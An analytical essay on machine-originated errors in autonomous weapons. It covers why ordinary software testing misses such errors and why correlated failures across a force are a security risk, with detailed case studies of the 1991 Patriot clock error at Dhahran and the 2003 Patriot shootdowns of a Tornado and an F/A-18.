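# Machine-originated error in autonomous weapons, and testing beyond ordinary software quality assurance

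## What machine-originated error is and why it is a security risk

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target even when nobody has hacked it and no part has broken. Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. It is meant to destroy enemy radars, but it dives on one of the army's own. Investigators find no intruder in the software, forged command or jammed signal. The munition ran the program its makers gave it, and that program produced the wrong answer for the scene below.

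An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A machine-originated error is a wrong output that arises in a system's own code, rules or trained model, without an attacker's interference. Such an error can cause an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. An unintended engagement whose victims belong to one's own or allied forces is called fratricide, or friendly fire. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons defined "unintended engagement" more broadly, to include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow (quoted in Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Center for a New American Security).

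Weapons can fail because of an attacker's actions or because of the machine's own errors, and it helps to keep the two separate. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adopts the Pentagon's list of causes of failure, which includes software coding errors separately from cyber attacks, jamming, decoys and human error. Accidents usually have several of these causes at once, so it is worth asking how much of each accident the machine's error explains and how well that has been established. It also matters whether testing missed the error or found it and nobody fixed it. For example, exercises had exposed the Patriot system's weak friend-or-foe identification, but it had not been fixed when an American Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft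 in Iraq in 2003.

### Four sources of error

An implementation fault is code that does not follow its specification, which is the written statement of what the software must do. For example, the specification for a hypothetical munition correctly forbids it to attack anything within two kilometres of a hospital. The software measures distance in metres, but a programmer enters the limit as 2 instead of 2,000. The protected radius is therefore only two metres, and the munition attacks a row of ambulances across the road from the hospital.

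In a specification error, the machine carries out a rule as written, but the rule is wrong for the conditions in which people use it. Suppose a harbour gun is programmed to treat a boat as hostile if it approaches faster than 30 knots and does not answer the radio. If a pilot boat with a broken radio exceeded that speed while hurrying in ahead of a storm, the gun would sink it, even though the programmers had coded the rule correctly.

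Something similar happened in the Soviet Union in September 1983, though a person assessed the machine's warning before any missiles were launched. According to Scharre, an automated warning system reported the launch of five American intercontinental missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he reported a malfunction. Scharre does not say whether the fault lay in the detection rule or in the code that implemented it, so the case may not be an exact parallel.

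A generalisation error is a trained model's mistake on inputs that its training did not prepare it for. Instead of writing such a model's rules, engineers show it many examples, each labelled with the right answer, and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (a non-profit research corporation that works for the US government), gives a simple example. If every training picture labelled "cat" shows a house cat or a tiger, the model will probably do badly on cougars. The paper calls this "neither an error in the design nor a bug in the code". Similarly, a weapon's model that learned to recognise armoured vehicles from photographs taken in dry country might mistake a combine harvester in a wet field for a rocket launcher.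 The usual name for the underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers trained and tested a model and the data it receives in use.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a much worse fictional case. An American missile-defence system scans sensor data and launches interceptors automatically. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare on the horizon, which the system classifies as a series of missile launches. It fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders who see them on radar order a retaliatory strike. Petrov faced a similar situation, except that his system did not fire automatically.

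The remaining source is interaction between systems that each work alone. Say a friendly radar hops to a new frequency to escape jamming, exactly as its designers intended. Overhead, a munition attacks anything that transmits on a list of enemy frequencies, also as intended. The new frequency happens to be on the list. Neither design team made a mistake that it could have found by looking at its own product. UNIDIR writes of "hidden interactions" that can occur despite careful design and testing, and the best-known example comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value in minutes. The first official report, which Scharre summarises, traced this to one automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours, and to the high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. (Later investigators disputed that account.)

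Real failures can be hard to classify. Scharre reports that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had not caught. The cause could have been a coding error or a specification that omitted the date line. The account also relies on a retired general's remarks on CNN, which are weak evidence for a technical diagnosis.

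### What ordinary software quality assurance checks

Software quality assurance checks that software meets its written requirements, called the specification. Reviewers compare the code with the specification, and automatic tools scan the code for familiar kinds of mistake. Programmers write unit tests, each of which gives one small piece of the program an input and compares the result with the output the specification requires. Integration tests do the same for several pieces joined together. Coverage tools record which lines and branches the tests have run, so the team can see what remains untested. After every change, the team does regression testing, which means running all the tests again in case the change has broken something else.

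Nearly all of this is verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that a system which meets its specification also does what its users need in its real setting. A weapon can pass verification and still fail validation, as the harbour gun does.

Verification needs an expected answer for each input. For the munition with the hospital rule, a tester tries a target on the hospital roof, at a distance of 0 metres, and the program correctly forbids the attack. She tries another at 5,000 metres, and the program correctly allows it. These two tests run both branches of the code, so the coverage tool reports 100 per cent, but they miss the fault, which a test at 1,500 metres would have exposed. Quality assurance can therefore find implementation faults, but only if somebody thinks to try an input that exposes them or a reviewer spots the mistake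 in the code (here, the 2).

Large programs keep some of their faults for that reason. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 where internal testing has been rigorous. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lower range would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably unrelated to targeting. By Scharre's account, NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, but that program had about 500,000 lines, and he considers the labour-intensive method unfeasible for programs with millions.

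The method fails differently on a specification error, because the expected answer comes from the faulty rule. The tester sends the harbour gun a simulated boat at 35 knots with no radio reply. The specification classifies such a boat as hostile, the program does too, and the test passes. Repeating such tests would not reveal the error. Finding it requires validation, which here means checking what boats actually do in that harbour.

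For a trained model, testers often have no expected answer to check the output against. Nobody can define a picture of a tank in terms of pixel brightness, and if anyone could, there would be little reason to train a model. Testers use people's labels instead. They hold back some labelled pictures from training and count how many the model gets right. The resulting score is a fair measure of performance on pictures like the ones they collected, but a poor guide to performance in different conditions, such as a wet field. Measuring code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, does not help either, since practically every picture runs through the same lines and a single one may bring coverage close to 100 per cent.

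Sparrow and colleagues think that testing many more situations would not be enough, at least for complex systems. There are too many combinations of current inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions to test them all. Random sampling fails as well, because a representative sample requires knowing how often each situation will occur, and nobody knows this for an autonomous system. They conclude that testers cannot establish that such a machine is dependable just by observing its performance from outside. Testers need to examine its internal workings to tell whether it perceived the scene wrongly, reasoned wrongly from a correct perception, or chose a bad action despite good reasoning.

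Looking inside the system may also show that there is nothing to repair. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects ground vehicles by their motion. If it misses fast vehicles, the implementation is faulty and engineers should be able to fix it. When it looks for slow ones, wind and stray reflections cause false alarms even if everything works, and raising the detection threshold to remove them also removes real detections. A stationary vehicle may be indistinguishable from some backgrounds whatever the design. In that last case the error, if it counts as one, is the decision to use the radar for a task it cannot do.

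Testing largely misses interactions between systems because of how people organise the work. Each project tests its own product against its own specification. Integration tests cover only the combinations that somebody assembles, and a radar and a munition may come from different companies, serve different branches of the armed forces, and first operate together in a war.

### Why this is a matter of security

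Computer security mostly aims to keep intruders out. Access control (passwords, cryptographic keys, permissions) limits who can command a system or change its software. In a penetration test, specialists attack the system as an enemy would and report any ways in they find. Neither is designed to find a limit that was set to 2 instead of 2,000. The operator who launches that munition is authorized to do so, and the digital signature on its software is genuine, because a signature shows only that the code is what the maker released. Even if the security team does its job perfectly, the munition will still attack the ambulances.

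Yet the harm can match that of a successful attack. Scharre lists fratricide, civilian casualties and unintended escalation in a crisis. Escalation can happen even when the weapon identifies its target correctly. For example, an autonomous drone on patrol during a period of tension might strike a real enemy radar when its commander did not want to start a war.

The harm from an error depends heavily on how long the error continues. Scharre defines "damage potential" as the harm a system could do, if it fails, before a human operator can correct it. Damage potential grows with the hazard of the task, the delay before anyone can intervene, the speed of attacks, the ammunition on board and the area the weapon can reach. He compares four anti-radar weapons, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that they all have the same fault: each mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

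The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it could hit a wrong target only if one lay in its narrow field of view during that time. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. This gives it far more opportunity to hit a wrong target, but each Harpy can strike only once, and the operators can stop launching them, though they may not be able to recall those already in the air. A hypothetical drone that asks a person to approve each target would do limited damage, because the person could refuse the next one. Without that approval, the drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, over 8 to 24 hours and perhaps thousands of miles.

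The comparison isolates the effect of control rather well, since the fault is the same in all four, but it assumes that the person who approves targets would notice the mistake. Scharre concedes that operators may not become aware of a failure until after it has happened, and that a person with nominal power to intervene in a very fast system has only "the illusion of control". Sparrow and colleagues likewise warn that machine decisions may sometimes be too rapid or too remote for adequate human oversight. The person in the loop limits how often an error recurs, but whether he prevents the first one depends on what he can see and how much time he has.

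A software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every other weapon of the same type, so Scharre wants militaries to consider the combined damage potential of all the weapons of one type operating at once. Sparrow and colleagues likewise argue that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, and they raise the possibility of "coherent failures", perhaps simultaneous, across a whole force. The story of the F-22s, if accurate, is a small example, because all eight aircraft had the same software and reached the same line on the map.

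This matters even when the average error rate is low. Suppose a force launches 1,000 weapons, each makes one attack, and each attack has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong attacks is $1000 \times 0.01 = 10$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1$. The number will nearly always be between 4 and 16, and will exceed 20 in fewer than one operation in 500, so a commander can plan for these errors, serious as they are.

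Suppose instead that all 1,000 weapons share one fault, which is triggered in all of them at once in 1 per cent of operations. The average is still 10 wrong attacks per operation, but 99 operations out of 100 have none and the other has 1,000. The standard deviation is about 99.5. Experience is also a poor guide, because the chance of fifty clean operations in a row is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 per cent, and a commander who had seen those fifty might reasonably think the weapon flawless.

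Real forces lie between these extremes, since weapons spread over a wide front will not all meet the trigger together. If the errors of any two weapons have a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total number of errors is $np(1-p)[1+(n-1)\rho]$, where $n$ is the number of weapons and $p$ is the error rate of each. Because $\rho$ is multiplied by $n-1$, even a small correlation greatly increases the variance in a large force. With $\rho = 0.01$, the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to 10.4.

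Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect. They make mistakes too, but different people judge the same situation differently, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. In other words, $\rho$ is low for people. It does seem lower for people than for machines, but still above zero, because soldiers share doctrine and training, and crews who have all learned to trust the same display may all believe it when it is wrong.

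### Is this only safety engineering?

A reader who accepts everything so far may still object to the word "security", because engineers have long used "safety" for the study of machines that harm people without anyone's malice. Much of the literature on autonomous weapons supports the objection. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) write that the fundamentals of testing will not change: testers still identify the system's tasks, decide what to measure, and choose the conditions in which to measure it. Sparrow and colleagues say that systems which act on simple thresholds, such as anti-lock brakes, pose no new problem for testers. They also point to precedents for cases where exhaustive testing is impossible, since the Pentagon already fields explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophe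 below one in a million or one in ten million. Arnold and Toner find that many basic principles of reliability engineering carry over to AI, although they see new difficulties too.

The shared fault is not new either. Engineers call it a common-mode failure, in which a single event disables several supposedly independent parts. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where one tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. The calculations about 1,000 weapons would apply equally to 1,000 water pumps.

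Unlike the water pumps, autonomous weapons face opponents who may deliberately trigger their errors. An opponent who learns which condition triggers an error, and can bring that condition about, controls how often it occurs. A safety engineer can then no longer argue that the risk is tolerable because the condition is rare. If the opponent can create the condition in half of all operations, the expected number of wrong attacks among those 1,000 weapons rises from 10 to 500 with no change to the software. Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a system's predictable behaviour to trick it into acting in a certain way. The provocation is an attack, but it requires no password and exploits a flaw already in the machine, so a penetration test that looked only for ways in would miss that flaw.

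Porter and colleagues offer some evidence that people are good at finding such flaws. In its first game against professionals, OpenAI Five, a set of programs that played the team video game Dota 2, did well early on, but before the game ended the humans had identified its policy and worked out how to beat it consistently. A retrained version defeated the world champions 2–0 the following year. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and some players began to win consistently. A system can beat the best opponents its makers test it against and still have a weakness that somebody will find. Someone exploiting a weakness of this kind may also have contributed to the 2010 market crash. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with using trading algorithms to manipulate the market, and a regulator said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for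 one of the conditions behind the crash.

A video game and a disputed market crash are imperfect comparisons for a battlefield. An army under attack cannot keep losing and trying again as Dota 2 players can. Some triggers are also beyond an opponent's control, such as the location of the date line, but others are easy to reproduce, such as a coat of paint or a particular speed of approach. An army that captures one of the weapons can also study it without coming under fire. Porter and colleagues point out that enough queries to a captured system can let someone recreate how it makes decisions, even if its software is unreadable.

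Testers want a weapon whose behaviour they can predict, but UNIDIR observes that a commander would presumably not want his own autonomous weapons to act too predictably, because that makes them easier to counter. Porter and colleagues suggest that testers have a team play the enemy, record how long it takes to discover the system's policy and a tactic that beats it, and compare this with the time the developers need to respond. By this measure, an error is mainly a safety problem if an opponent would need years to find it and the developers could correct it in a week, but it is a security vulnerability if an opponent can find it in an afternoon and every weapon in the force has it.

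## Patriot at Dhahran, 1991: a rounding error in the clock

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, a Patriot air-defence unit, was protecting the air base about two miles away but did not fire. The main account of the failure is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency. It traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

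The battery failed to attack a real target, so the incident was not an unintended engagement. It is still an unusually clear case of machine-originated error, because no account suggests that anyone tampered with the software, and readers can check most of the arithmetic with a calculator.

### How the radar follows a missile

A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be at the next look, using the object's speed and the time since the last detection. It then processes only the radar returns from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the system finds the object inside the gate, it confirms that the object is a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system finds nothing and has no target to engage.

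The prediction multiplies speed by time, so a small error in time becomes a large error in distance. A missile flying at 2,000 metres per second covers 20 metres in a hundredth of a second.

### From a tenth of a second to 687 metres

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and stored the count as a whole number. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. Computers work in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

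$$\tfrac{1}{10} = \tfrac{1}{2^4}+\tfrac{1}{2^5}+\tfrac{1}{2^8}+\tfrac{1}{2^9}+\tfrac{1}{2^{12}}+\dots$$

The computer's registers (its small, fast storage areas for numbers) held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the series off. The mathematician Douglas Arnold, in *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* (1996), gives the resulting error as about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second on the clock. GAO does not print that figure, but it reproduces GAO's results. Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, and

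$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds.}$$

GAO gives 0.3433 seconds and converts this to a shift of 687 metres in the range gate. (The same row of its table lists a clock reading that would make the error 0.3333 seconds, presumably a misprint, since the other rows fit.)

Dividing 687 metres by 0.3433 seconds gives a closing speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere in the report, GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, and does not explain the difference. The last column below uses the lower speed.

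| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Alabama that maintained the software, told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli measurements had shown a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for 100 hours, by which time the shift would have reached 250 per cent.

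### Why rounding alone does not explain it

*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), by the computer scientist Robert Skeel, identifies a gap in this explanation. To predict where a missile will be, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If it converts both clock readings with the same slightly low value of 0.1, both times are wrong by about a third of a second after 100 hours, but subtracting one from the other cancels nearly all of the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud moves two millimetres.

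According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling because of an improvement. The original program was some 20 years old, and programmers had modified it several times for the Gulf so that it could cope with fast ballistic missiles. One of their changes was a new routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. Suppose the earlier pulse arrives at time $t_1$ and the later one at $t_2$, and write $\varepsilon$ for the relative error of the old conversion, which is $2^{-20}$, or about one part in a million. If only the later reading goes through the new routine, the computer calculates

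$$t_2 - t_1(1-\varepsilon) = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon t_1.$$

The last term grows while the system stays on. After 100 hours it is 0.3433 seconds, so the computer places the gate more than half a kilometre too far along the missile's path.

Skeel does not say who told him about the routine, and GAO does not mention it. His objection to the simpler story holds either way, because consistent rounding could not have moved the gate by hundreds of metres. If he is also right about the routine, the failure was an ordinary implementation fault in which someone changed a calculation in some places and overlooked the others.

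The design was also questionable. In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) discusses a question from another engineer, Martyn Thomas, about why the calculation used the time since start-up at all. Time since the beginning of the current radar scan would have stayed small, and so would the error. Ladkin also points out that GAO does not say whether the system's requirements set a maximum running time. If they did, the software may have met its specification, and the battery was running outside its operating envelope, the stated conditions in which a system has been shown to work and may be used.

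### How certain the cause is

The Army was less sure than GAO about the cause. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on internal Army documents, reports that Army investigators considered the software the most likely explanation but thought nobody would ever know the exact reason. One difficulty was the lack of recorded data, because the Patriot had no built-in recorder and American commanders had decided against portable ones, which they feared might shut the system down.

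A rival explanation that circulated in the summer of 1991 was that this Scud flew faster than usual and exceeded limits in the tracking calculation. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), an internet post summarising a magazine article, attributes this explanation to a retired officer from the Patriot project. The account is second-hand and predates GAO's investigation, in which staff examined the relevant programs and machine instructions and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. A faster Scud would have made the shift larger, but after 100 hours the clock error was enough for Patriot to lose a Scud flying at normal speed.

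People could see that something was wrong but could not correct it. The battalion's commander, Major Larry Hollars, was watching the Scud on a monitor in his bunker. According to the Seattle Times, he could see when it was about 20 miles from the base that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. Orr's summary says the crew received warnings by voice and data link but had no target on their display to engage. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* (1991) reported that no Patriots were launched, which agrees with GAO, although Ladkin's analysis assumes that an interceptor was launched and missed.

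A working clock might not have saved the soldiers. GAO's later report *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence that a target was destroyed in only about 9 per cent of Patriot engagements, and weaker evidence of success in another 16 per cent. The Army had collected too little data to calculate a true success rate, but these figures do mean that Alpha Battery could have tracked the Scud correctly, fired at it and still failed to stop it.

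### The test that would have found the fault

The fault would have shown up in an endurance test, in which testers run a system for as long as its users will and then check that it still works. After about 20 hours, the Patriot would have stopped tracking simulated Scuds. Testers could have avoided most of the wait by setting the clock forward to 3.6 million tenths of a second, or 100 hours.

A short test would almost certainly have missed the error. Ten minutes after start-up, the clock is off by about 0.0006 seconds and the gate is out of place by about a metre, so a simulated interception would succeed. Repeating the test after every software change would give the same result. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation required shutting the system down for at least one to two hours. Because a restart sets the clock back to zero, a battery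 was most accurate just after an update.

The only endurance test GAO mentions took place after the war. Nobody seems to have run one earlier, probably because of how they expected armies to use the system. The Patriot's designers meant it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, staying in one place for only a few hours at a time to avoid detection. In the Gulf, armies put it in permanent positions to guard cities and bases. Anyone who expected crews to switch the computer off by the evening would have seen no point in a four-day test. This was a failure of validation, because the tests reflected the expected use rather than the real one.

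A long test also provides little evidence about even longer running times. If the error had grown a little more slowly, a Patriot could have passed a 24-hour test and still failed at 100 hours. The tested duration therefore has to be a limit that users know about.

### What the Army knew and what it told the crews

The Israelis did use recorders on the Patriots they controlled. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office received their data showing the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February. But they thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They never used the data to work out when tracking would fail altogether, although the calculation is only $8 \times 50/20 = 20$ hours.

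On 21 February, according to GAO, the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. The message did not specify how long was too long. Officials saw no need for more detail because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. The Seattle Times instead reported that technicians treated the problem as minor and sent no alert. GAO's account is later and gives a date, so the office probably did send the message. But a crew that read it could not have known that 20 hours was already dangerous.

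A precise warning would have been easy to follow, because restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and removed the accumulated error. It might also have arrived in time. Alpha Battery began its last run 100 hours before the attack, on 20 or 21 February, at about the time the office sent its message. An instruction to restart every eight hours could have prevented the failure without new software.

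The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the time it took to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. According to the Army documents behind the Seattle Times report, the tape carrying the software was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but was not loaded into Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates may be correct if the tape was elsewhere in the country until the 26th.

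Testing had missed the fault, but field data revealed it in time. The programmers corrected the code within five days, while the crews kept using the old version without a usable limit on how long they could run the system.

### Did the acquisition process cause it?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), blames the failure on how the US military buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials and contractors settle the requirements first, then design and build the system, and hear from its operators only near the end, when changes are difficult and expensive. Ding uses Dhahran to introduce this theory, his alternative to two established accounts of military accidents. He attributes the failure to a "considerable disconnect between Army users and software contractors" and argues that developers could have found the problem earlier if they had understood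 how crews would use the Patriot.

The people responsible for the software believed that crews ran it for a few hours, which fits the lack of an endurance test. Alpha's crew ran it for four days, and nobody compared that belief with actual use.

Consulting operators earlier may not have helped. When Raytheon, the contractor, developed the Patriot, the system's likely users were crews in Europe who expected to move every few hours, so they would presumably have confirmed the designers' assumption. No one had yet used the system to guard a fixed site against Scuds. Ding accepts that operators cannot anticipate every use, but he thinks developing software in repeated cycles, with user feedback in each, uncovers more hazards.

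By early 1991, however, the Patriot's software was already changing in something like those cycles. It was modified six times during the conflict, in some cases in response to data from the field. If Skeel is right, one of these changes created the fault by correcting the time in some parts of the program but not in others. Software that is revised frequently needs to be tested just as frequently under realistic conditions, including realistic running times.

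The evidence points against Ding's further argument that the Army could not have prevented the accident by improving its own culture and structure. The Project Office and the batteries both belonged to the Army. Army officials did not extrapolate from the eight-hour data and sent a warning that did not say how many hours of running were too long, and American commanders declined the recorders. The contractor's distance from users may explain how the fault reached the field, but the Army had two weeks to tell its own crews to restart their computers.

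## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: friendly aircraft classified as missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft as if they were missiles, the opposite of the error at Dhahran, where a battery failed to fire at a real missile. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a US Army battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. No published inquiry mentions enemy interference in either case. Both cases involved operator error as well as computer error, however, and the evidence about the computer's role is much better for the Tornado than for the F/A-18.

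In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects but does not fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it works as an autonomous weapon system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes than Safeguard did, where the air is more crowded and the computer has more chances to confuse one kind of object with another.

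Studies that Hawley worked on before the Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The computer's rules were "brittle": they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army initially told crews not to use the mode. That changed in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement. After the Gulf War, the Army was confident in automatic operation.

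### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the British loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, was coming directly towards them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew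 to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and they fired.

The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many different types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started down towards the base. The ministry has not published the criteria, but a single rule that covers both fast, steep dives and slow, shallow approaches may also match a jet coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

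This was a specification error. The board did not report any departure from the program. The computer classified the aircraft as missiles because they met its criteria, which were wrong for a war in which coalition jets were constantly flying home over Patriot batteries. As with the hypothetical harbour gun, a unit test would not have revealed the error.

The aircraft also had a fault. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, which the cockpit instruments might not show. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew could not have known they needed them.

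The battery was also missing equipment and information. Its Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, although if the power failure had silenced the whole transponder, Mode 1 would not have helped. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, but it means that the battery was working alone. The crew launched the missile.)

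According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's earlier report on the Patriot puts the time at less than ten seconds. The board's figure is probably better because the board had access to the recorder and witnesses, though the two figures may describe different parts of the sequence. The board believed that, given a little more time, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

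The board names eight contributory factors without ranking them. Besides the criteria, the silent transponder, the missing codes and the battery's isolation, they include the rules of engagement, the crew's doctrine and training, flight routes planned without regard to where the Patriots were, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. By contrast, investigators for US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

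The transponder's failure seems to have been necessary for the accident, since the RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented it. But transponders fail, and the designers of a weapon that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility have to expect that some friendly aircraft will not reply. The rule that led the system to classify an aircraft that did not reply as an attacking missile was therefore also a cause. The machine's part in the Tornado's loss is well established, although it was one of several causes and a person made the final decision.

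That person's experience is less clear. A 2004 press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes the crew as inexperienced, but the ministry says they were fully trained. Both may be true, because the training focused on recognising generic threats and neglected Iraqi weapons and false alarms.

### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby while keeping their computers in automatic mode. The system then could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look at each target before engaging it.

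In his account, the events of 2 April began with a false track, a report of a ballistic missile that did not exist. He attributes this to electromagnetic interference, unwanted radio energy that can disturb what a radar receives. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer already had one on its list, so the first available launcher came to ready and fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. There was no missile for the seeker to detect, but White's aircraft was nearby, and the PAC-3 hit it.

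Part of this account is inference. Hawley cites no document for the false track or the order, but they presumably come from his team's research, for which it read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people who knew the system. He does not know whether the tactical director was unaware that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He says he has "never believed" that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18. His account of the seeker fits the known design of the PAC-3, but he offers no recorded data from the interceptor to confirm it.

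The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different account, from a summary that CENTCOM released more than 20 months after White's death. According to the summary, a Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also mistook the aircraft for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command post ordered two missiles launched.

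The public record does not settle whether CENTCOM's or Hawley's account is correct. In CENTCOM's account, a real aircraft was misidentified as a missile and the order to fire was intentional, while in Hawley's, the missile was a phantom and an order caused a launch nobody intended. CENTCOM did not explain how operators could confuse an aircraft with a much faster ballistic missile. A phantom track would explain this, because the radar would not have been measuring the aircraft at all, but the interference would then have had to mislead two batteries in compatible ways. Hawley himself wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which sounds closer to CENTCOM's account.

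The machine's role is therefore less certain than in the Tornado's case. If Hawley is right, the system produced a wrong output and then acted on it, and its design used "ready" to mean both a state of preparation and, in automatic mode, permission to fire. CENTCOM attributes the mistake to the operators and does not say what information the computer gave them.

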